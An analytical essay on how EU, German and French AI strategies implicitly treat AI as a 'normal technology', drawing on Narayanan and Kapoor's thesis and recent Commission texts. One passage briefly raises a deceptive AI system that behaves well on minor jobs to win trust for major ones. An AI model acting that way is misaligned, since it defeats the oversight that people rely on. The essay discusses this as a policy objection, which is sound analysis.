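# Why European official AI strategies treat AI as a normal technology

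## Two views of AI, and who writes European AI policy

The European Union and its 27 member states have published strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s. Most present AI as a tool that firms, hospitals and public offices should adopt to raise productivity and improve services. A government that holds this view can plan over decades, training workers, helping small companies buy software and writing safety rules for particular uses. A government that expects AI to do most cognitive work soon would have to ask where tax revenue will come from if wages shrink, and how to secure access to systems that foreign companies control.

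In their official statements, European governments and EU institutions mostly take the gradual view of what AI will do for society. Judging their position requires some care with words, because people who talk about advanced AI often conflate several different claims.

### AGI, superintelligence and growth

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a study from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, uses this definition and acknowledges that some experts reject the term. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced the belief that it will arrive soon to "corners of Silicon Valley" and noted that the idea was gaining ground in high-level policy debate.

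Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. Explosive growth means economic growth about ten times faster than in recent decades, often put at 30% a year or more. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

AGI and superintelligence refer to what a machine can do, while transformative AI and explosive growth refer to what happens to an economy. Someone who expects AGI within five years can still doubt explosive growth if they think factories, courts and hospitals will take a long time to make use of AGI. A technology can also transform an economy slowly. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved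 engine.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, drew similar distinctions in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He added recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and argued that it does not imply humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. A laboratory might automate its own research and still wait 10 to 15 years for the clinical trials of a new medicine. Conversely, he thinks existing models could transform the economy, given a couple of decades of adjustment. The claims are therefore logically separate but related, because explosive growth is much more likely with AGI than without it.

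AI capabilities have advanced quickly. In late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. But they are still less dependable than their best results suggest, and methods for controlling them are imperfect.

### The normal technology thesis

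The best-known statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They describe present AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argue for treating it as one.

They begin by dividing technical progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, sometimes with changes to laws and the structure of firms. They argue that benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI, so models can improve enormously in a year while the economy barely changes.

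Each stage has its own limits on speed. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways their makers miss. The American company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help doctors detect cases they haven't yet spotted.

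Product development faces different limits. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. Many trades also rely on tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and which each organisation may have to teach a system separately.

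The essay uses the history of electricity to argue that organisations also adapt slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from putting electric power into plants designed for steam. The gains came when they redesigned the whole floor around the production line, and hired and trained workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

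Much depends on whether better AI could remove these limits. The case that it could not is strong for drug trials but weaker for some of the others. Building a product around a model, writing down tacit knowledge and redesigning a workflow are all cognitive work, and AI that could do most cognitive work would presumably do some of this too. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start, without having to restructure existing operations. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that change will be gradual because automation makes a task cheap and people then move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. On their account, the set of "economically valuable" tasks keeps shifting, so there is no single moment when machines take over most of it.

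Narayanan and Kapoor are more radical on superintelligence. They consider the idea, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They argue that what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans owe their power far more to knowledge and tools than to biology. They see AI as another tool, so they argue that AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI. They grant that machines win outright at chess, where fast calculation decides the game, but expect few real tasks to resemble it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

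Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising without limit, and want to control AI by stopping capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. They reject the idea that a human should approve every decision, since the human would either cancel out the benefit of automation or approve decisions without checking them. They prefer audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the security rule that a program should have no more access than its job needs. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' or users' intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They argue that a system that took orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

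That last point assumes that good behaviour in minor jobs predicts good behaviour in major ones, which would not be true of a deceptive system. Narayanan and Kapoor are aware of this objection and treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can manage with better tests and the help of AI. Readers who doubt that will find the thesis much less convincing on safety than on economics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice follows from the same view. They favour resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Resilience measures include early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, all of which would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Other measures are riskier. Releasing models openly, for example, spreads power and helps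 defenders if AI is normal, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They would pursue such measures cautiously and stay ready to change course. They do not analyse military AI.

### What the authors have revised

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that, contrary to a common misreading, their forecast of slow change does not depend on AI research stalling. They added that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. Capability results alone cannot test it, so the speed at which AI enters consequential work is a better measure.

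Kapoor and Narayanan also pointed out that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The American journalist Derek Thompson did so in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they agreed that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing damage. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They added that adversaries can match the most capable models within months, so restrictions delay them only briefly. This matters for governments because AI can create security problems quickly even if it changes the economy slowly.

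Their position on recursive self-improvement has shifted more. In the 2025 guide they said the field was nowhere close to it, but admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In July 2026 Narayanan told an audience in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity of that kind, and that companies could achieve self-improvement in the lab without putting everyone out of work. The following month the pair reported early evidence from two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). In November they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation whose subjects include the prospects of self-improvement and the bottlenecks to AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and write that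 adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change".

### An analyst's label

A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still be important. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity at the start of their essay, and Narayanan has since compared its scale to that of the industrial revolution. They have conceded that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, fairly objecting that "normal" is the wrong word for a view that seems to expect something very like AGI within a few decades.

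European officials seldom use the phrase "normal technology", but analysts apply it to them. Aalborg University does so in course material on Danish AI policy, writing that Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal but may need new institutions if it is exceptional. European policy differs from the essay's policy advice in places. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect it is a mistake to class whole fields such as hiring or insurance as high-risk, and the EU's AI Act does something close to that. A strategy still belongs to the normal technology view if its drafters expect AI to spread over decades and stay under human control, even if they disagree with that advice. Some drafters may never have considered the alternative view.

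### Who speaks for Europe

No single body writes European AI policy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws, runs spending programmes and checks that member states comply. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, is the most visible European voice on AI. A law such as the AI Act passes only if the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, agree on the same text. The Council normally needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Council, which is separate from the Council of the EU, brings together the national leaders to set political direction but passes no laws.

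Member states run the hospitals, schools and armies and levy most taxes, while the EU's annual budget is roughly 1% of their combined income. Each government also writes its own AI strategy, which does not commit other countries.

The documents this system produces differ greatly in legal force. A regulation, such as the AI Act, is the strongest because it applies directly in every member state. Parliament and Council agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 (Csernatoni 2024, *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) and adopted it the following year. A directive, the other main kind of EU law, sets a result and leaves each country to write the rules that achieve it.

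Most of what people call EU AI strategy takes the form of communications, which are policy papers in which the Commission explains its views and plans. An action plan is usually a communication with a list of measures and dates. A communication creates no legal duty for firms or national governments, and has practical effect only when laws or money follow. Money sometimes does follow. Csernatoni puts the AI share of the EU's Digital Europe programme at €2.5 billion for 2021 to 2027.

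Advisers' reports have less official authority. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote an influential report on European competitiveness in 2024 at von der Leyen's request, but the Commission was free to ignore it. Think tanks have no official standing, even when their staff are close to officials.

These differences matter most in discussions of AGI. Negele and colleagues quote von der Leyen telling a budget conference in 2025 that AI might approach human reasoning the next year, when officials had once expected this around 2050. They also cite the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan from the same year, which mentions that the next generation of models might bring AGI closer. The speech and the plan show that the idea has reached the top of the Commission, but neither obliges anyone to prepare for it.

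## What EU strategies say about AI and what they leave out

The 24-page AI Continent Action Plan mentions AGI in two sentences. Whether those sentences are stray remarks or signs that the Commission has changed its view of AI depends on the surrounding text. Four things in a strategy are especially informative: the AI capabilities its drafters expect, the economic growth they expect, the targets they set, and any plans they make in case AI advances much faster than they assume. Since 2018, EU texts have changed a lot on capabilities but much less on the other three.

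### From the first strategy to the Draghi report

The Commission's first AI strategy, published in April 2018, compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, and called for more than €20 billion of public and private investment a year over the 2020s. The comparison mostly conveyed how large the change would be, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor later used electricity to explain why change takes decades.

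A White Paper of February 2020 also outlined a law. The Commission proposed strict rules only where both the sector and the use were risky, so a program that schedules hospital appointments would normally escape them even though healthcare is a sensitive field. Under this approach, the danger comes from where people use AI, and a model that can do many different things has no obvious place. The AI Act later added rules for such models. Both documents came out before ChatGPT, when few governments discussed AGI, so it would be wrong to read much into how little attention they give it.

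Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness followed in September 2024. The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* describes it as part of a wider rethinking of EU economic policy, in which governments returned to steering industry more actively. Draghi blamed Europe's weak technology sector for much of its productivity gap with the United States, and saw AI as a chance to stop the gap from widening. He wanted Europe to build AI into industries where it was already strong, such as cars, energy and pharmaceuticals. The European Commission adopted this approach, and its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) cites Draghi when explaining which sectors the Commission's next strategy will target.

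### What the Commission expects AI to be able to do

The Action Plan also briefly describes technical progress. The European Commission wrote that in two years AI models had gone from processing text to reasoning, handling several kinds of data and acting as agents that carry out tasks by themselves. It expected the next generation of frontier models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence" that matches human abilities. The word "towards" leaves open how far from that goal the models would be. Developers were releasing new generations about once a year by then, so a reader who took the sentence at face value would have expected the leap by 2026 or 2027.

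The Commission used this forecast to argue for more computing power. It appears in the section on AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training models, just before a passage on how many processors the next wave of models will need. The only other mention of AGI comes a page later, where the Commission argues for investment funds because companies need capital to grow if they are to develop AGI. The Commission does not discuss jobs, tax revenue or who would control such a system in either passage.

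Six months later, the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task that humans can. This is a stricter standard than being able to do most economically useful cognitive work. The Commission wrote that progress in memory, reasoning and autonomous behaviour was "paving the way" towards AGI, but gave no date.

The passage falls under the heading "Supporting AI as a production factor", where the Commission describes AI as an economic input alongside the traditional ones, which economists usually take to be labour and capital. But a machine that could do any cognitive task would not remain an input alongside labour for long, because firms could use it to replace much of their workforce. The Commission does not discuss this consequence. It turns to Europe's sovereignty and competitiveness, and announces a Frontier AI Initiative.

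This initiative is the clearest sign in the 2025 texts that the European Commission wanted Europe to build advanced models as well as use them. The Commission planned to bring together leading companies and research groups, draw on the EU's public supercomputers, and hold EU-wide competitions to develop open frontier models. The competing projects would get free time on the supercomputers, and public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe would get the models. A related scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, would support basic research, particularly on safe and secure frontier AI.

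The strategy uses the word "frontier" broadly. It occurs more than a dozen times, and the Commission applies it to models for factories and to a model of the Earth system for weather forecasting, neither of which needs to be close to AGI.

The Commission went further on defence, noting an expectation that frontier models could deliver "strategic and military superiority" and promising highly secure computing centres for training defence and space models. This is one of the few passages in either strategy to describe advanced AI as able to shift the balance of power between states, which is much closer to how people who expect transformative AI talk about it.

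Von der Leyen gave her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official sheet of quotes and initiatives, reports that she called herself an optimist about AI and said it brings possibilities and risks "as with any powerful new technology". Few officials have come closer to stating the normal technology view. But the first AI initiative on the sheet is to bring together the main frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier".

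The sheet doesn't define "pacing the frontier", but in context it presumably means controlling how fast the most capable models advance. If so, the pledge fits poorly with the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger lies mainly in how people deploy AI, so in their view slowing the development of models would achieve little. The pledge makes far more sense for someone who thinks capabilities might advance faster than the means of controlling them.

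In the same speech, von der Leyen argued that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. The two positions are compatible, because a continent that buys its best models from abroad has good reason to care how fast and how safely foreign companies build them. But her argument is less ambitious than the Commission's position in 2025, when it called European models with cutting-edge capabilities a priority.

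She made a similar concession on 30 November, when she received a blueprint on industrial AI from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens and her special envoy on the subject. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), a Danish news agency report, she acknowledged that Europe is "perhaps" behind in building the most advanced models but said it is very well placed to use AI while preserving social cohesion. Snabe said more bluntly that Europe was far behind the United States and China in developing AI.

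Von der Leyen also announced a new phase of AI that day, meaning its move into physical industries. Bracy reports in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* that she told reporters AI is "no longer something we only experience on our screens". Her examples were robots that weed fields in France and German hospitals that use AI to tailor kidney cancer treatment to each patient. Both involve the spread of existing technology and don't require more capable models.

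### The growth they expect

None of these texts is known for a growth forecast, and the two 2025 strategies contain none. The largest economic benefit estimated in the Action Plan is from translation. The European Commission cites a study in which better language technology could raise trade between EU countries by up to €360 billion. In Apply AI, the Commission hopes to "accelerate productivity growth" but gives no rate.

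Press accounts of the blueprint suggest a similarly modest idea of success. The euro area has grown by only about 1% a year over the past two decades, as B.T. notes, and at best AI could help to remedy this. Doubling the rate to 2% would be a major success by recent European standards, but it would still be far from explosive growth.

The Commission mostly writes about competitiveness, which is a relative measure, and this partly explains why its strategies don't forecast AI's effect on growth. Europe could close its gap with the United States at 2% growth or at 20%, and officials who care mainly about the gap have little need to know which. The drafters may not have asked whether growth could leave its historical range, so the missing forecast does not imply that they expect AI to do little for growth.

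### The targets they set

The figures in the Action Plan are mostly about computing infrastructure and investment. In February 2025, two months before the Action Plan, von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for AI infrastructure, notably up to five gigafactories. Each would contain more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, about four times as many as the largest of the existing AI Factories, the EU's name for its smaller supercomputing centres. The European Commission also wanted to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to meet the needs of business and government by 2035. One reason it gave for the slow schedule was that getting permits for a data centre in Europe often took more than four years.

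A good deal of the plan is also about helping firms use AI. Only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted it as of 2024, and the Commission's examples of success show the kind of use it had in mind. The Spanish textile firm Canmartex developed a system that spots likely faults in knitting machines before they spoil the fabric. Mindchip, an Estonian start-up, built machine vision for autonomous ships, and the German biogas company Gas Grün used an AI control system to get more energy out of its plants. All three had help from the Digital Innovation Hubs, an EU-supported network of local advice centres.

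Apply AI is even more practical. It has a section on each of ten groups of industries and one on the public sector, and the European Commission mobilises about €1 billion from existing programmes to fund it. Hospitals would get AI-powered screening centres to detect cancer and heart disease earlier. Drug developers could compete for computing time by finding treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's, and some cities would test self-driving vehicles. The Commission also promotes an "AI first policy" in every sector, under which firms and public bodies consider AI when they have a problem to solve and weigh its benefits against its risks.

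Both strategies emphasize adoption, but neither sets a target for the share of firms that should use AI. In Apply AI, the Commission promised to propose an investment target later.

Snabe's blueprint, *Europe's industrial AI opportunity*, is more definite. It has ten initiatives, each with a 2030 goal and steps to take within 12 months, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). It covers health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Von der Leyen had named all of these except robotics in September. Snabe also wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and better access to finance.

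His most ambitious target is for Europe to hold 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from less than 5% today. He also recommends a European chip design house, and European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity. These proposals would do much more than help firms buy existing software. They fit the recurring theme of sovereignty in the 2025 strategies, since a company that automates its factories with foreign models on foreign computers can lose access to both.

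The compute target is weaker evidence of Snabe's expectations for AI than it may seem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one* that an independent group, which included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, had set the same target in September. The group's target was part of a strategy for transformative AI, while Snabe's was part of a blueprint for industry. A government might want 15% of world compute because it expects machines to do most cognitive work within a few years, or because it wants German factories to run on European servers.

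### What the words show

The table below gives a hand count of four words in the English texts of the two 2025 strategies, as a rough measure of what their drafters were thinking about. The count includes headings and footnotes but not annexes or web links. The full name of AGI followed by its abbreviation counts once, and related forms such as "adopt" and "adopted" do not count. The last row covers only the AI passage, about 120 words, of the official sheet on the 2026 address.

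| Text | AGI | Superintelligence | Adoption | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Continent Action Plan (April 2025) | 2 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| Apply AI Strategy (October 2025) | 1 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| State of the Union 2026, AI passage of the official sheet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One use of "adoption" in the Action Plan refers to the Commission adopting the plan itself, and two in Apply AI refer to adopting official documents. The other 37 uses are about adopting technology, compared with three mentions of AGI. The real imbalance is larger, because the Commission often writes "uptake" when it means adoption.

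The word "productivity" appears only six times across the two documents, which is more surprising because they present AI as a tool for growth. Much of the text is about getting organisations to use AI at all, on the assumption that this will bring benefits.

Word counts like these can show emphasis but not belief. The 2026 address contains none of the counted words, yet its pledge to pace the frontier is probably the most striking statement on advanced AI in any of these texts.

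### Plans for a faster course

Snabe, an EU adviser, was supposed to deliver a conventional report in March 2027. He instead presented a blueprint with initial recommendations at the end of November because, B.T. reported, he thought AI was moving too fast to wait. EU advisers rarely change official timetables for this reason.

In the blueprint, Snabe also gives Europe a deadline of about 12 to 18 months to create momentum and direction. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) presented this in its headline as the time left to catch up in the AI race, but the passage that B.T. quotes concerns only Europe's chance to be among the leaders in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. Snabe is worried that Europe will lose a market. He could be right about that even if models stopped improving tomorrow, and the deadline would not help a finance ministry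 decide what to do if they improved much faster.

Von der Leyen spoke just as urgently, saying that innovation must reach Europe's hospitals, factories and farms "in months". Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that any hospital system can move at that speed, but she was making a demand on European institutions, not a forecast. The blueprint itself is not binding (The News International, *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race*, 2026), but von der Leyen said the Commission would review the recommendations and follow them up with action, according to B.T.

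In the blueprint, Snabe proposes changes to taxation and the welfare state, according to Gaveas (2026) in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, an article for HuffPost Greece. Such changes would matter a great deal if AI shrank the wages that governments tax, and no earlier EU text discussed here addresses the subject.

These proposals may not be central to the blueprint, since the longer accounts in EUbusiness and B.T. leave them out. Europe's ageing population also gives governments reason to reform taxes and welfare whatever happens with AI. Snabe seems to be thinking at least partly about a shortage of workers, because he advises using AI first where labour is scarce, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Von der Leyens KI-Berater will unmenschliche Jobs ersetzen* (2026). A tax reform designed for that shortage could look very different from one designed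 for a lack of work.

The 2025 strategies contain some tools that would help detect faster change. In Apply AI, the European Commission promised to monitor AI's effects on the labour market in order to "spot potential disruptions", and to set up an AI Observatory with indicators for each sector. It also offered training to workers whom AI might displace. These measures are sensible under almost any forecast. But the strategy sets no threshold at which the Commission would act on the Observatory's findings, and its planned policies are mostly about retraining. Retraining helps workers who lose their jobs while other jobs remain, but it would help much less if machines could also do their new jobs.

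Outside its passage on AI, the European Commission's State of the Union sheet lists several emergency plans. Under an Emergency Security Protocol, one member state could summon all the others to agree on a joint response to a threat. A separate framework for emergencies at the EU's borders would take effect under defined criteria, and there would be a heatwave plan and a firefighting fleet. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a promise to keep working with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Early warning is useful if someone has decided how to respond to it, but the sheet contains no such decision for AI.

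In the Action Plan, the European Commission also wrote that the EU should gain experience with the AI Act before considering further legislation on AI. Companies that had complained about regulation probably welcomed this. This approach is reasonable if AI changes gradually, but it is harder to reconcile with the same document's forecast of a leap towards human capabilities.

### How far the "normal technology" label fits

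In both of its 2025 strategies, the Commission wrote that AI was heading towards AGI, and it has not retracted this. Neither strategy contains a testable claim against AGI, such as a prediction that models will stall well short of human ability. The texts therefore do not support the conclusion that the Commission disbelieves in AGI.

Neither strategy mentions superintelligence or explosive growth. This omission is weaker evidence than a denial would be, because it has many possible explanations. Officials may consider the idea foolish, too speculative for an official paper, or someone else's responsibility, and some may never have thought about it.

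AGI is a different case because the Commission mentions it, then writes the rest of each strategy as though it had not. The dates in the Action Plan are hard to explain otherwise. The Commission forecasts that the next generation of models will bring a leap towards AGI, yet it wants data centres to meet demand by 2035, perhaps ten generations later. Either it did not mean the forecast very seriously or nobody compared the two passages. The second seems more likely, since a large organisation drafting by committee can easily miss such a mismatch.

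None of the main EU strategies deals with the economic side of AGI. This omission can fairly be defended in any single document, but it is harder to defend across the whole set. These are industrial strategies, and a paper about helping small firms to use AI is not the obvious place to discuss the end of wage labour. The AI Act also deals separately with the risks of the most capable models.

The "normal technology" label therefore describes the Commission's plans well. Its targets suit a technology that spreads through existing firms with public help, and its few safeguards depend on having time to notice problems and respond. Expecting AGI does not by itself contradict this, since Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep rising. But they give reasons to think that institutions will slow the effects and that people will stay in control. The Commission has adopted most of their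 conclusion without making the argument, so it has no obvious way to tell when the conclusion has stopped being true.

The pledge to pace the frontier does not fit the view of AI as a normal technology. The tax and welfare proposals may not fit it either, depending on what Snabe wants to change and why.

In Apply AI, the European Commission called on member states to align their national AI strategies with its sector-by-sector approach, though it cannot make them do so.

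## How national strategies compare

National AI strategies in the EU resemble one another partly because governments planned them together. In 2018 the Commission and the member states agreed on a Coordinated Plan on AI, which encouraged every country to write its own strategy. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reviews how the plan is going, and its method shows that the partners count the spread of specific uses of AI as progress. Working with the Commission, the OECD picked twelve uses, three in each of four sectors, and studied how far they had spread. These uses include farm robots, medical imaging, predictive maintenance and automated driving. The review has no obvious place to record a system that could do most cognitive work, because such a system would cut across all twelve uses.

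Governments share this approach but differ in how much they want to build advanced models themselves and in how they talk about the future.

### Germany

The German government adopted its High-Tech Agenda (Hightech Agenda Deutschland) in July 2025. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, the agenda includes AI among its six key technologies and builds on an older national AI strategy. The agenda's AI roadmap, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, followed in May 2026 with 25 dated milestones. By 2028, more than 70% of health and care providers should be using AI to help write their records. By 2029, more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers should be using it in their core processes, and by 2030 Germany should have 4,000 AI start-ups, four times as many as in 2025.

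Germany's headline goal is for 10% of its economic output to be "AI-based" by 2030. The milestones don't define this term, so a steel mill that uses AI to schedule repairs might count in full or hardly at all. The most generous reading is that the government meant output that would not otherwise exist, and that Germany started from nothing in 2025. AI would then add about two percentage points to annual growth, which would be a large increase for Germany but far from explosive growth.

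The German government also expects almost every job in the country to involve AI by 2030. In the same roadmap, it writes about preserving and creating good jobs, so it evidently imagines people working with AI. None of the milestones covers AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or the possibility that AI might do many of those jobs by itself.

Germany's roadmap covers frontier AI as well as factories. The government wants at least three European frontier AI labs by 2028, which would develop their own models and run products on a large scale. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is responsible for this milestone, and a planned competition would favour new model designs over copies of existing ones. By 2030 Germany wants to have helped develop one of the next leading models, systems or tools. The stated reasons are commercial: it would create value and attract investors.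 A government that expected such models to shift the balance of power between states would probably have given other reasons.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since sounded less ambitious. At a cabinet retreat in August, he said that Germany didn't need to develop the most capable models everywhere, and that specialised, practical tools mattered more to many companies (Hesse 2026, *KI-Offensive*). According to a news agency report from the retreat, *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026), the government had apparently given up on a real top position and now wanted to be number three. Research spending from a special investment fund would still rise by 60% in 2027, finance minister Lars Klingbeil said (Hesse 2026).

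The retreat's guest list fits this mixture. The German Federal Government's *Strengthening competitiveness and innovation* (2026) records keynote speeches by the heads of Siemens and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. Ministers discussed how Germany could remain a strong industrial nation in the age of AI, watched an interceptor drone in flight, and saw how the federal police use AI.

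### Large words and modest examples

German ministers describe AI in grand terms. In October 2025 Merz broke ground for an AI park in Heilbronn. He compared the site with Thomas Edison's laboratory, from which "the electrification of the world began", and said that Germany was already in the middle of a fourth industrial revolution (Bundesregierung 2025).

This is compatible with the normal technology view, although taken literally it means that AI is transformative. Germans have heard the phrase before. Industry and government have promoted "Industry 4.0", meaning networked and automated factories, since 2011. The economics minister, Katherina Reiche, relaunched the Industry 4.0 platform in July 2026 with AI as a priority. *Reiche* (2026), an article on a German public information site, says the goal is to make AI a standard part of industrial work by 2030. The revolution has thus been under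 way for fifteen years, and its next stage is for factories to use AI routinely.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, similarly makes large claims for AI but illustrates them with a rather modest example. When the government published its technology roadmaps, he called AI the greatest opportunity of our time to "completely redefine prosperity", according to *German government publishes technology roadmaps for six key technologies*. In a Bundestag speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), he called it the most profound technology of our time. His example was a Munich founder whose software makes production processes up to 20% more efficient, which is a large gain for a factory but a small one for a technology described in those terms. The founder's first customer was American, and Wildberger used the story to argue that German rules are too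 slow.

In September 2026 the German government reacted sceptically when President Trump proposed using the word "superintelligence" for AI in public communication, according to the agency report *Bundesregierung will am Begriff Künstliche Intelligenz festhalten* (2026). This reaction doesn't show how soon the government expects superintelligence, because someone who thinks it is two years away could also object to using the word for today's chatbots.

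Merz came closer to the question of speed at the government's digital summit in November. Kerl's *Merz* (2026), published on the website of Merz's party, the CDU, gives the message as being that we are already in the midst of an epochal change and that AI must follow human values. AI often develops faster than politics can act, but Merz did not think this justified rushing regardless of the consequences and pointed to the rhythm of human life, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Merz* (2026). This position is nearly the opposite of von der Leyen's demand for change within months. It is easier to defend for a hospital than for a ministry that has to secure access to foreign models, where delay has different consequences.

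Germany could add a plan for faster change to its Hightech Agenda Deutschland roadmap, which calls itself a living process and allows milestones to be linked to different scenarios, depending on "external developments". A sudden advance in AI would surely qualify, although no milestone is linked to such a scenario. The Chancellery also set up an AI taskforce in the summer of 2026. Its first job was to take stock of the government's existing AI measures, according to *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026).

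### France

France launched its strategy in 2018 and began with research. The first phase had a budget of €1.85 billion and paid for AI institutes, professorships and the Jean Zay supercomputer, according to *National Strategy on AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database. The second phase aimed to spread AI through the economy. The Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit court, dates this phase to 2023–2025. A third phase began in 2025.

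The French government talks about the technology itself as a contest. Its *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) opens with a foreword by François Bayrou, then prime minister, written weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with a cheap and capable model. Bayrou called DeepSeek a Chinese meteorite, asked for a European "strategic awakening" and described technological domination as "the new mother of battles". France has more reason than its neighbours to think it can compete, because it is home to Mistral AI, the best-known European developer of large language models. The state investment bank holds a stake in the company. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment, much of it for data centres.

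Despite the talk of a race, French policy in practice treats AI largely as an ordinary technology. In *Osez l'IA*, the adoption plan that completed the strategy, the government tells firms that AI can help them save time on invoicing, improve customer relations and organise their logistics better. It complains that too many still hesitate because they can't see what AI would do for them. By 2030 it wants all large companies, 80% of small and medium-sized ones and half of the very smallest to use AI.

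France is also one of the few countries where official advisers considered a faster course and openly rejected it. In March 2024 a government-appointed commission, co-chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, reported that it expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic acceleration of growth. Events can prove that forecast wrong, whereas the EU strategies make no forecast that can be tested in this way. The French government has since cited Aghion in a call for projects, for the idea that AI brings a change of economic paradigm and an opportunity for growth. Aghion also helped write September's independent strategy for transformative AI, which is consistent with the commission's forecast because a government can prepare for faster growth without expecting it to happen automatically.

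It is unclear whether the French state could react quickly. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, has asked the government to account for each numerical goal of the first two phases, including one to win 10% to 15% of the world market for embedded AI by 2025. The deputy also asked which decisions were delayed during the eight months when the post of national AI coordinator was vacant.

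### A joint vision built from use cases

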